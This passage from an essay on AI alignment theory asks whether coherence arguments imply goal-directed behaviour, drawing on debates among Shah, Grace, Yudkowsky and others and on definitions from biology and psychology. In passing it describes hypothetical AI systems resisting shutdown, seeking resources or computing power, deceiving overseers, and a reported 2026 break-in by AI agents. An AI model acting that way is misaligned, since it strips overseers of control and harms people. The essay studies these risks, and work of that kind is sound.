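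Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes, and he is sceptical of the argument that competition and the threat of sure losses will make capable agents do so. His results show what agents tend to do if they care about outcomes. Whether an agent cares about them may depend on its training, but doesn't follow from coherence.

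## Whether pressure towards coherence produces goals

Even if coherence doesn't imply goals, coherent agents might nearly always have them. Katja Grace argued along these lines in her March 2021 AI Impacts essay, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepted that any behaviour fits some utility function. In her view, this shows only that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, and coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

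### Grace's argument

Grace's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent's preferences can conflict with one another even if an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour.
2. An agent with conflicting preferences wastes things it values, so it has a reason to remove the conflict.
3. When it does so, it usually ends up with a more consistent version of the preferences it started with.
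4. An agent with consistent preferences works against itself less, so it moves the world further in the direction it favours.
5. Pressure towards coherence is therefore, on average, pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

To illustrate the conflict, Grace imagines an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. An observer could say that the assistant likes agreeing to things, which would make its behaviour coherent. But suppose it wants the user to have a membership, to have a better one and to keep more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next. Then it is giving away money for nothing, and because it prefers money to nothing,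 it has a reason to change.

This assumes that an agent has internal preferences that an observer can't simply infer from its behaviour. Grace defends the assumption by comparing two parked cars. The couple in the first car are happy to sit there. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's plan. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument. Likewise, a creature twitching on the ground might be doing exactly what it wants, or it might be twitching because its urges conflict. If they conflict, and it can notice and correct this, it will stop twitching.

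The pressure can also come from outside the agent. Designers have a reason to make their machines more coherent, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Grace focused on agents that reform themselves and expected the other routes to work similarly, though she hadn't thought them through. In one of her examples, an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and then the owner's AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be perfectly coherent, if it values red balls more on Tuesdays, but the owner still has a reason to change it because together they have wasted money.

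Step 3 is essential, because an agent can become more coherent without becoming more goal-directed. Suppose an agent doesn't mind whether it trades a red ball for any number of blue ones between ten and fifteen. It might buy a red ball for fifteen and later sell it for ten, losing five blue balls. It could avoid such losses by valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones, by becoming indifferent to everything, or by wanting only to ride a dolphin. If there were plenty of balls but no dolphins within reach, the dolphin-lover might be much less goal-directed than the agent was before. Grace guesses that agents mostly settle on something like the price of twelve, and that AI systems in particular will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. The axioms don't imply this, because it depends on where agents start and how they change.

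She also left open how strong the pressure is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so it can't be overwhelming. Some agents may also be able to avoid losses without becoming fully coherent. Thornley's agents do this by never choosing an option worse than one they have turned down.

### Agents that already care about something

Shah replied in the comments on the AI Impacts essay that Grace had misunderstood which argument he was criticizing. He thought her argument worked if we assume that an agent cares about things and that these things are probably simple, but then we have assumed goal-directedness from the start. He had been arguing against people who start from intelligence alone and use the axioms to conclude that a superintelligent agent will seek resources and kill us all.

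Shah thought that a superintelligent system would probably care about things, but that this depended on how people built it. It hadn't been obvious in advance that expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, couldn't reach general intelligence, and he doubted that such a program would care about anything. He was unsure whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

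In response, Grace distinguished between weakly and strongly having goals. An agent *weakly* has goals if it has some sort of drive towards something, at least sometimes, and *strongly* has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She argued that superintelligent machines will weakly have goals, that anything with weak goals has a reason to become an expected utility maximiser, and that these machines will therefore strongly have goals. Shah agreed with this account of their disagreement. He thought the argument for the step from weak to strong goals was reasonable, though nobody knew how strong it was, and he doubted the step from intelligence to weak goals. Grace then wrote a summary of the question for AI Impacts, which Shah approved.

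They also agreed that the pressure probably disappears when an agent has no goals. The robot that works through a list of ten thousand movements has no drives, so there are none to make coherent. A robot that makes the same movements because of flickering, conflicting urges might gradually become an agent that systematically pursues some of them. The shopper with circular tastes has a reason to stop paying traders to swap her fruit. Grace didn't know whether the pressure becomes substantial as soon as an agent has any drive, or only once it pursues its goals almost as effectively as possible.

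Another commenter thought a single scale from weak to strong goals was too simple. People pursue several goals that they can't all maximise at once, and often settle for middling results across them. Obsession and addiction are intensely directed, yet they haven't come to dominate in intelligent animals. This is consistent with Grace's view, because a utility function can put weight on many things at once, but it means an agent could become more coherent without becoming single-minded.

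### Health points

Richard Ngo's more basic objection was that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected utility maximiser. Shah had shown that the behavioural definition applies to every agent. Grace's alternative refers to preferences inside the agent, but in a footnote she suggested that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this is another behavioural definition. He thought the claim that agents with weak goals have a reason to become expected utility maximisers had no clear meaning yet, not that it was false.

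He compared expected utility to the health points of game characters, who die when their points run out. We might prove that in some class of games it is always better to have more points. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, so something like health points must apply to them, but that doesn't tell us what a person's health points are or whether more would always be better.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem of this kind would be a great advance if it showed that doctors deciding whom to treat first should reason as if each patient had a number of health points. He thought it would be useful even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that it might help doctors set priorities, but said it would mislead someone designing an artificial liver, because health points don't describe cells or metabolic pathways. He thought that anyone designing a general AI system in terms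 of utilities would be making the same mistake. Adam Shimi hoped to rescue utility functions by allowing only those that fit some assumptions about how agents think. Ngo noted that early symbolic AI researchers had also tried to match internal concepts to mathematical formulas and had failed badly, though he admitted that the analogy was loose.

The example of the two parked cars makes Grace's position look stronger than it is. We can ask the couples what they want, because the parts in conflict are people. To find a conflict inside a machine, we would first have to know which of its parts are preferences. We could wait to see whether its behaviour changes, as we could wait to see which car drives off, but a machine's behaviour can change for reasons unrelated to conflicting preferences, such as a worn motor.

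### Starting from the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Shah's post, accepted his main argument but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever made the claim it refuted. On her reading, Yudkowsky's coherence arguments show that an agent already assumed to be goal-directed must maximise expected utility, and hence that expected utility is the right mathematical model for it. Yudkowsky would then be inferring coherence from goals, as Omohundro did.

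Shah replied in his later review that it hardly matters whether Yudkowsky made the claim, since readers came away believing it. He agrees with Kosoy about the logic, writing that the theorems "simply describe how a goal-directed agent should think". "Should" is safer than "does" here, because the shopper with circular tastes and the weak chess player have goals but are not coherent.

Kosoy added that we learn little from even this inference unless we limit what the utility function can be. She concluded that von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions aren't the right ones for studying goal-directedness, and that people should look for better ones.

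Kosoy's own reason for expecting capable machines to have goals was general intelligence. Shah had offered Google Maps as a program that plans without seeking resources or trying to survive. Kosoy answered that it works entirely within a model that people gave it. A generally intelligent system has to build its own detailed model of the world, she argued, and any sufficiently good model will show that resources are useful for carrying out plans. She also didn't think it made much difference if the system only proposed plans and left people to act on them, because someone who blindly follows a plan they can't understand is in effect an extension of the machine.

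This gives a reason to expect that a general planner will know that resources are useful. Whether it will try to get them depends on what it uses that knowledge for. Shah's robot, whose excellent predictions never reach its motors, knows the same facts but doesn't act on them. Such a robot may be a poor example of general intelligence, but then the argument depends on how we define intelligence, not on coherence.

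A co-author of the paper by Leike and colleagues offered another argument that intelligence leads to goals. Most policies are enormous tables with no pattern, too large for any machine to store. An agent that makes one of two observations and takes one of two actions at each of 135 steps can face about 10⁸¹ histories, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any policy a real machine follows must therefore have a much shorter description. Shah replied that the randomly twitching robot is easy to build. The policy "always wave" has an even shorter description, so a limit on length rules out most policies without favouring the goal-directed ones among the rest.

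### Training that grades outcomes

In the comments under Shah's post in 2026, Yudkowsky argued that the objection about histories did not account for how the argument works in practice. Reinforcement learning usually grades an AI system by what happens later, so it gives low grades to strategies that go round in circles. Natural selection does the same to animals, which is why most of them behave as if they ranked the things they want. A system could in principle prefer histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference. Yudkowsky cited the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as something AI agents could do only because training had made them coherent enough.

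An example shows why he thought the appeal to histories fails here. Suppose an agent starts the day with an apple and ten cents, and training grades it on the fruit and money it has in the evening. If it pays a cent for each swap and goes round the circle of apple, cherry and banana twice, it finishes with an apple and four cents. An agent that refuses every swap keeps its apple and ten cents, so training favours refusal. The circling agent may have wanted exactly that series of swaps, but that doesn't help it, because its grade doesn't depend on what it wanted.

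However, the result depends on what the trainer grades. A trainer who gives a point for each swap will produce an agent that swaps fruit all day, and one who gives a point for each movement that matches a list will produce the twitching robot. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends mostly on his premise that the trainer grades later outcomes.

A commenter who defended Shah made a similar point by dividing the argument into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will seek things like resources and survival. The commenter read Shah as saying that the second claim doesn't support the conclusion without the first. For example, an agent might want to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment, and a very capable agent could satisfy that desire without seeking power. The commenter agreed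 that training could provide a reason to accept the first claim, especially training that rewards a system when a check confirms that it has completed a task, but complained that Yudkowsky's earlier writing had tended to take that claim for granted.

The two sides are close on what to expect. Shah's defender thought we should strongly expect powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but that no theorem guarantees it, which leaves room for people trying to make such systems safe. *Foom & Doom 2* is pessimistic about making advanced AI safe, though less so than Yudkowsky, and lists preferences about consequences as one of three apparent sources of its disagreement with him. On Yudkowsky's side, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, also calls it very likely that superintelligent AI will show goal-oriented behaviour. *Instrumental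 convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) is more sceptical of the predictions that people draw from such arguments, and suspects that the idea that almost all goals lead to the same means is too vague to have predicted anything.

Even if training rewards outcomes, the agent it produces may not have those outcomes as goals. For example, training might reward a robot in the five-cell corridor for reaching a charger at the left end. A robot that looks for the charger will score perfectly, but so will one that always moves left. If the trainer sometimes moves the charger to the right end, the robot that always moves left will fail in those cases. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for systems trained in many different situations, where few fixed routines would score well.

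A system might also acquire resources without representing them as something to get. One commenter described how a chess program that learns how widely to search for moves could do this. If a wide search used up the computer's memory, the operating system might close other programs to free some. The chess program could then search further and win more often, so training would reinforce the wide search even though the program did not represent the other programs at all.

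### What counts as a coherence argument

Part of the 2026 exchange was about the title of Shah's post. The title originally said "imply", but Rob Bensinger suggested "entail" in 2021 because "imply" often means only "make likely" in everyday speech. By 2026 the title read *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. One commenter thought the post made a valid point but its title was false and had misled many people. Training a system to maximise reward, which is roughly what developers now do, is enough for the argument for goals to work.

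Shah's defender still thought the title was correct. People usually introduce coherence by imagining an agent that skilfully satisfies its own preferences, whatever they are, and this implies nothing about whether the agent has goals. If "coherent" instead meant "effective at bringing about future outcomes", a coherent agent would have goals, but partly because the definition included them.

The reply was that "coherence arguments" is the best name available for a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument about training, and that anyone who wants to narrow the term should first suggest another name for the rest. Shah's defender answered that Yudkowsky had combined a prediction about how developers will train AI with a claim about how effective agents behave, and that people had only ever called the second a coherence argument. On the wide definition, some coherence arguments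 do support a conclusion about goals, but the goals still come from the prediction about developers. Bensinger had also suggested the title "Coherence arguments require that the system care about something", which would have avoided the dispute.

Shah's defender also gave an example of coherence failing to appear. In it, a class of teenagers trades on a pretend stock market. They don't care how much pretend money they end up with, but they love to make the prices show funny numbers such as 69 and 666. The market will be full of easy profits that nobody bothers to take.

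Someone answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to whoever traded consistently. Suppose every student starts with $100, and each share will pay $10 at the end of term. A student who buys a share for $69 to put that number on the board has $31 left and can't do it again. The seller has gained $59. On this view, markets push towards coherence even if nobody in them cares about being coherent.

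This works only because students without money can't trade. If the teacher topped up every account each morning, prices could stay at funny numbers all term. The seller also needn't care about money. She may have sold at $69 because she wanted to see the number too, and she gained money only because she was on the other side of the trade. The market therefore favors students who have money, whatever they want. Shah's defender replied that whether an AI system cares about outcomes is the question in dispute.

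## Defining goal-directedness by adaptation to change

Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* examines what it means for a system to care about outcomes by comparing two players of noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches through the possible continuations, assuming that its opponent will always make the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other uses a lookup table that lists a move for every position. If the table contains the moves that the search would find, the two play identically, and we couldn't tell them apart by watching ordinary games.

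Suppose the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses. Under the old rules, both players would complete the top row if they had crosses in two of its squares and the third was empty. Now the searching player looks for another square, while the table player still completes the row and loses.

Shah took this to show what we mean by a goal. If an agent has a goal, we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. This is how people predict that a machine built to fetch coffee will resist being switched off, even if nobody has tried switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

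Under one family of definitions, an agent has a goal if it would change its behaviour to keep reaching the same result when circumstances change. The woman travelling to her brother's wedding qualifies because she hires a car when the line closes. The shopper with circular tastes also qualifies, despite her inconsistent preferences, because she rides a bike to the next town when the market is shut.

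### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

Long before anyone worried about advanced AI, biologists and philosophers wanted a definition of this kind to explain how a salmon or a kidney can work towards an end, without supposing that it has intentions. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes an account that Sommerhoff developed in 1950 and the philosopher Ernest Nagel defended in 1977. On this account, a goal-directed system has two main properties. It has *plasticity*, which means that it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistence*, which means that it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%.

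The standard problem for this definition is a marble in a bowl. A marble released anywhere on the side ends up at the bottom, even if someone flicks it on the way down. Nagel thought that the marble clearly had no goal, so he added a requirement called *orthogonality* to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law.

Okasha finds this requirement somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. The amount of water in the blood doesn't alone determine what the kidneys do, since diseased kidneys respond differently to the same amount. But the marble's height on the side of the bowl does determine how strongly gravity pulls it back. In a healthy body, though, the amount of water also determines the response. The two vary independently only if we imagine different kidneys, and we could just as well imagine a bowl of a different shape.

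Okasha thinks attempts to make this account work have arguably failed, because no single version can exclude the marble, pick out one goal for each process, and also allow for goals that are never reached. A salmon, for example, may be heading for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up.

Changing the circumstances can at least help identify a single goal. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright about freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Light and oxygen normally vary together, so the plankton could be following either. Experiments with artificial light separate the two, and Wright concluded that the goal is to keep the light constant, even if the movement benefits the plankton in some other way.

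### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of configurations, its *basin of attraction*, towards a much smaller set of *target configurations*, and continues to do so despite disturbances. This definition includes a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. It also includes a team of builders with their materials, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. A computer that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess qualifies too, because if we overwrite the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.41421.

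A ball in a valley also counts as an optimising system, but only a weak one. If we put a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot lifts it over the barrier. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree that depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from and how large they can be.

He counted a tree as an optimising system, because it grows back after someone cuts it down, but he didn't call it a goal-directed agent. He suggested that agency may have something to do with *retargetability*. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it push the ball to the highest point instead, whereas no change that small would redirect the ball without the robot. One reviewer of the essay thought that learning was what distinguished agents, because an agent can steer many different worlds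 towards a result without knowing in advance which of them it is in.

Flint gives a table of moving billiard balls as an example of a system that doesn't qualify, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. But if "every ball is still" can be a target, the table reaches it from almost any starting position, whichever balls we nudge. The definition therefore has to limit what counts as a target, much as the argument from coherence had to limit what utility can depend on.

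### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have a practical test for whether an animal is pursuing a result. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it to get the food or out of a habit that the lever triggers. The two look the same as long as the rat likes the food, so psychologists teach it to dislike the food, away from the lever, and then see whether the rat still presses the lever.

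Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other half, the control group, an aversion to the free food. They created these aversions by making the rats ill with an injection of lithium chloride after they ate (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

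The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. Those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. The two groups had aversions of similar strength, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to food they now disliked, because pressing produced no food. They must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they later learned about the food.

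In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) write that the ability to combine a goal with new knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps starts to stretch.

After enough training, rats often fail the test. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports that, in both animals and people, behaviour is usually sensitive to the value of the outcome after moderate training but not after extensive training. Dickinson argued that this happens because an overtrained animal presses so steadily that it no longer experiences any connection between how much it presses and how much reward it gets, not because of the amount of training itself. He concluded that the same activity can be either an action or a habit, depending on how it was trained.

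Dickinson later set out two criteria for goal-directed action. The animal's behaviour must depend on whether it currently wants the outcome, and on whether the action brings the outcome about. So if food that used to follow one action starts to follow another, the animal must be able to learn this. Okasha thinks the second criterion is too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn new causal connections.

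### Discovering agents by changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal definition based on something like the second criterion, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

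Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It heads left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. Suppose experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. The two probabilities swap, and the mouse heads left. Alternatively, leave the cheese alone and make the floor so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four. It should again head left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right.

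Further changes show what the mouse is after. If its position stops affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice stops affecting where it ends up, it also stops adjusting to the cheese's location, which confirms that it was adjusting because of what its choice would bring about.

Kenton and colleagues turned these tests into an algorithm that uses experimental results to label some variables as decisions and others as goals. They proved that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent maximises expected utility after every change. The proof therefore covers only agents that are already coherent. The definition itself doesn't require this, so it can include a weak chess player, who adapts but not always well. The labels also depend on which variables the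 experimenter includes. If the experimenter doesn't record the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as the goal.

This definition excludes the marble. Suppose we fit the bottom of the bowl with a spring that throws anything that lands there back up to the rim. Rolling down would no longer bring the marble to rest at the bottom, but the marble would still roll down.

The definition also excludes the thermostat, which seems to have both persistence and plasticity. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They treat AI systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would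 produce a different policy, but the finished policy usually no longer adapts. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

### Five properties people expect

Adaptation is only part of what people have in mind when they call something goal-directed. In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed the literature and extracted five properties:

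- *Restricted goals.* Not every utility function can be a goal.
- *Explainability.* Attributing the goal to the system helps to explain and predict its behaviour.
- *Generalisation.* The system adapts to changes in its environment and continues to pursue the goal.
- *Far-sightedness.* It takes long-term consequences into account.
- *Efficiency.* The more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it pursues the goal, though it needs only a minimal ability to achieve it.

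They offered these as tests for proposed definitions, not as a definition. They found nobody who denied that goal-directed systems generalise, at least when reasonably competent. Far-sightedness came almost entirely from writing about AI risk, and a rat that wants a pellet now can be goal-directed without it. As the billiard balls show, adaptation needs the first property as well, because almost anything counts as adapting if anything can be a target.

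### The robot and the alphabet

The twitching robot fails every version of the test, because it never adjusts its movements to secure a result. It always reaches the end of its list, but this no more makes it goal-directed than always reaching the ground makes a falling stone goal-directed. The version with a random number generator also fails, because its movements vary but not in response to anything.

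The robot that wants to twitch passes the test if it values its arm's movements. If it values only the signals it sends to its motors, a test that changes only the outside world can't distinguish it from the ordinary twitching robot.

The fixed-rule agent does better at first. If we move the apples to the far end of the table, or offer different fruit beside them, it still takes an apple. Someone who tried only these changes would conclude that it wanted apples. But it also takes an apple if we make it averse to apples, as Adams and Dickinson made their rats averse to a food, or if we let the apples rot. Given the French menu, it takes a banana.

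The fixed-rule agent is also not trying to get whatever comes first in the alphabet. Suppose it chooses by pressing labelled buttons, and a fault swaps "apple" and "cherry", so that pressing either button registers the other. An agent trying to register the alphabetically first name on the menu would learn to press "cherry", but the fixed-rule agent keeps pressing "apple" because that label comes first.

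### Which changes count?

Nothing adapts to every change, and even the marble adapts to some.

| | Adjusts to | Doesn't adjust to |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding guest | A cancelled train | A change of venue that nobody tells her about |
| Table player | Any legal move by its opponent | A reversed winning condition |
| Thermostat | An open window | A heater that cools the room |
| Marble | A new starting point | A hollow halfway down the side |
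| Fixed-rule agent | Apples in a new place | A French menu |
| Twitching robot | Nothing | Everything |

If a wedding guest goes to the wrong venue because she couldn't have known it had changed, we don't take that as evidence that she lacks a goal. Kenton and colleagues likewise count only changes that the agent has a chance to learn about. But a twitching robot without sensors can't learn about any change, so it would never count as failing to adapt. To exclude it, a definition must also require that the agent actually adapts to something.

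The same difficulty comes up with real animals. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They then gave the rats an injection that made them ill, some immediately after a session with the sugar water and others six hours later. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but not the first action. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again since their illness also performed the first action less. A rat may have to discover that it no longer likes something before the change in its preference affects what it does to get that thing.

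The second action passed the test from the start, and the first passed only after the rats tasted the sugar water again. Balleine and colleagues nonetheless attribute the change in the second action to a Pavlovian process, in which nearness to the reward drives the response, and think that the first action depends on the value the rat has learned through experience. If they are right, an action can pass the test without the rat performing it for the sake of the result.

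A goal-directed action can also fail a devaluation test because the test is poor. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that if researchers don't reduce the value of an outcome enough, they will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. People who still quite like a food, for example, have a reason to keep working for it.

Conversely, a system may pass only because nobody has tried the right change. Portia spiders make long detours to reach their prey, sometimes losing sight of it, and seem to plan the route in advance. According to Okasha, experiments show that the spider uses a rule of thumb, choosing its direction by whether it sees horizontal lines. In the spider's usual surroundings, this rule leads it to the prey.

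There is no neutral way to count the changes a system can handle, though Flint's measure of robustness suggests doing so. The ball can start from infinitely many points in the valley. Adding the robot helps with barriers, but Flint notes that it also creates many new ways to fail, such as a single wrong bit in the robot's memory. Whether the robot makes the system more robust depends on how much barriers matter compared with memory errors.

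Even Shah's example has more than one possible interpretation. Someone who enjoys making rows of three, and doesn't care about winning, would also keep making them after the winning condition is reversed. To distinguish this person from the table player, we need a change that affects how to make a row, such as a rule that every mark goes in the square opposite the one the player chooses. So we have to suspect a particular goal before we know which changes to try.

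This suggests that we should attribute a goal to a system only relative to a particular range of changes. The thermostat keeps the room warm when the weather changes, but not after every change to its wiring. To know whether the heating will cope with January, we need to consider only changes in the weather. To know whether a machine will resist being switched off, we need to consider cases where somebody tries to switch it off, and its success in other circumstances is only indirect evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the goal predicts the behaviour already observed, which maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures.

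### A table that covers everything

If we give the table player a second table, for the reversed game, and a way to tell which rules apply, it now passes Shah's test, although it only looks up moves. We can add another table for any further change we think of.

Shah remarked that the original table isn't very large. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks, and many of them never come up in play. A table for both games therefore needs at most 39,366 rows. But if there are 20 rules that can each be on or off, the table needs up to 19,683 × 2²⁰ rows, or about 20.6 billion, while the searching player only has to read 20 rules. In practice, a machine that adapts to a wide range of changes is therefore unlikely to be using a table, but this doesn't settle whether such a table would be goal-directed if someone built it.

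One answer is to look at where the table came from. A commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* argued that creating the table, or even specifying it, must have required goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed that some goal picks out the table from all the possible ones, but pointed out that this goal needn't be inside the system that uses the table. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat is similar. But if a random number generator happened to print the same table, the two tables would produce the same moves after every change, so someone predicting the player's moves would have no reason to care which one it uses.

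A table that covers enough changes also contains a causal model of the part of the world it deals with, even if the player never uses the table that way. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers a doctor who treats patients for two diseases that we can't observe directly. If we cure one disease throughout the population and watch how the doctor's treatments change, we can work out how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other. The method recovers the causal model exactly if the doctor always adapts optimally. In simulations, it still identified the causal structure with high accuracy when the agents were allowed fairly large errors. It needs only the doctor's choices, so it would work equally well if the doctor looked them up in a table.

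We can write any agent's behaviour as such a table, because a policy covers every possible history, and any change the agent can notice becomes part of its history. The searching player's table would include everything it would do after reading new rules. The mouse's behaviour would also fit in a table, if its history includes the trials in which it learns where the cheese is. No agent departs from its full policy, so adapting has to mean that the policy prescribes different actions in different circumstances, and that these actions lead to the same result.

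On this reading, the complete table is goal-directed, because its entries for the ordinary game and the reversed game differ in the ways that winning requires. We can write a complete table for the twitching robot too, but its entries depend only on the clock. Shah's original table player differs from the searching player because its table covers too little, not because it is a table. Anyone who still thinks the complete table lacks a goal must believe that goal-directedness depends on how a system arrives at its actions, for example by an internal search.

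## Defining goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour

Under another family of definitions, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps us predict what it does. Someone who plays noughts and crosses against the complete table can predict its next move by working out which square would best help it win, without knowing how it chooses. That is enough to make the table goal-directed under these definitions.

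The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict that a system will do whatever makes sense given the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. Dennett contrasted it with the *physical stance*, "the standard laborious method of the physical sciences", in which we predict behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's construction. We can take either stance towards anything, but one usually works better than the other.

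Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. A game-playing computer is much simpler to describe by its goal. For example, the Go program AlphaGo contains a neural network that can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is one short sentence.

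### Fernandez's reply to Shah

Fernandez used this idea to make a connection between coherence and goals that he thought Shah had missed. He argued that a system's behaviour will seem goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model the system as maximising a utility function.

One way to define "best" is by how little effort a prediction takes. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but it is usually easier to ask what we would do in its position if we were trying to win.

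The other way to compare them is by length. Suppose we have to send someone a program that predicts the twitching robot. We could send one that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that models the whole world, gives a utility of 1 to whatever the robot's twitches actually cause and 0 to everything else, and then picks the behaviour with the highest expected utility. The second program is longer and predicts no better. If the robot's movements follow a complicated pattern, both programs have to contain the pattern, and the second still needs a model of the world. So the robot is coherent but not goal-directed.

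Fernandez expected that the best way to model most systems more intelligent than us would be as expected utility maximisers, and that systems we model this way would usually seek computing power and try to survive. He left the argument for the first expectation to another post.

Shah answered that many people without technical training have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, and asked whether they should worry about their laptops taking over the world. If a system is goal-directed whenever a goal is the observer's best way to predict it, then it can count as goal-directed just because the observer knows little about it.

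The intentional stance can be useful even to people who know exactly how a system works. The chess program's programmers know every line of its code, but they still predict its moves by asking what would win. An observer with unlimited time and computing power would never need to consider winning, so even here the effort-based definition depends on what observers can do.

Measuring by the length of the shortest program removes most of this dependence on what we know, since that length doesn't change when we learn more. It does change with the programming language. Fernandez pointed out that switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. This amount hardly matters for a system with very complicated behaviour, but for a robot whose movements take 100 bits to describe, a translator of 1,000 bits could reverse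 the result.

What we know still affects which descriptions we can find. The essay *Goal-directedness* notes that falling objects became much easier to explain once people had the notion of gravity. It also gives the example of an agent that collects some of several apparently identical objects, seemingly at random. If we learn that the objects it collects share a property we can't see, then a goal explains its behaviour well.

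A commenter on Fernandez's post raised a more practical problem. Suppose we want to know whether a proposed AI system would deceive us. To apply the definition, we have to work out how the system would behave and compare this with what various utility maximisers would do. But if we can work out how it would behave, we can tell whether it would deceive us without using the definition.

### Agents and devices

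Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system receive inputs and produce outputs, and considers two hypotheses: that the system is a *device*, described by a rule from inputs to outputs, or that it is an *agent*, described by a utility function it tries to maximise. Each hypothesis covers many possible rules or utility functions, each with a prior weight. The probability of the observed behaviour under a hypothesis is the weighted average of its probabilities under these rules or utility functions.

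The observer starts out thinking that the two hypotheses are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device.

The experiments took place on a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The system was a triangle that could move up, down, left or right. A device could react only to its last action and to what was in front of it: a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible actions in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. An agent's goal was to reach one particular balloon, so there were four possible goals. Devices and agents could both make mistakes, and the observer didn't know how often.

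To see how the calculation works, suppose the triangle is already moving right along an empty corridor and takes ten more steps towards the magenta balloon, with the other three balloons behind it. If it is an agent, the probability of these steps is about 1/44. This is 1/4 for having the magenta balloon as its goal, times 1/11 for taking the best step ten times out of ten when its reliability is unknown. If it is a device, the probability is 1/286, because nothing in the prior favours any of the four actions in this situation. The triangle is therefore an agent with probability

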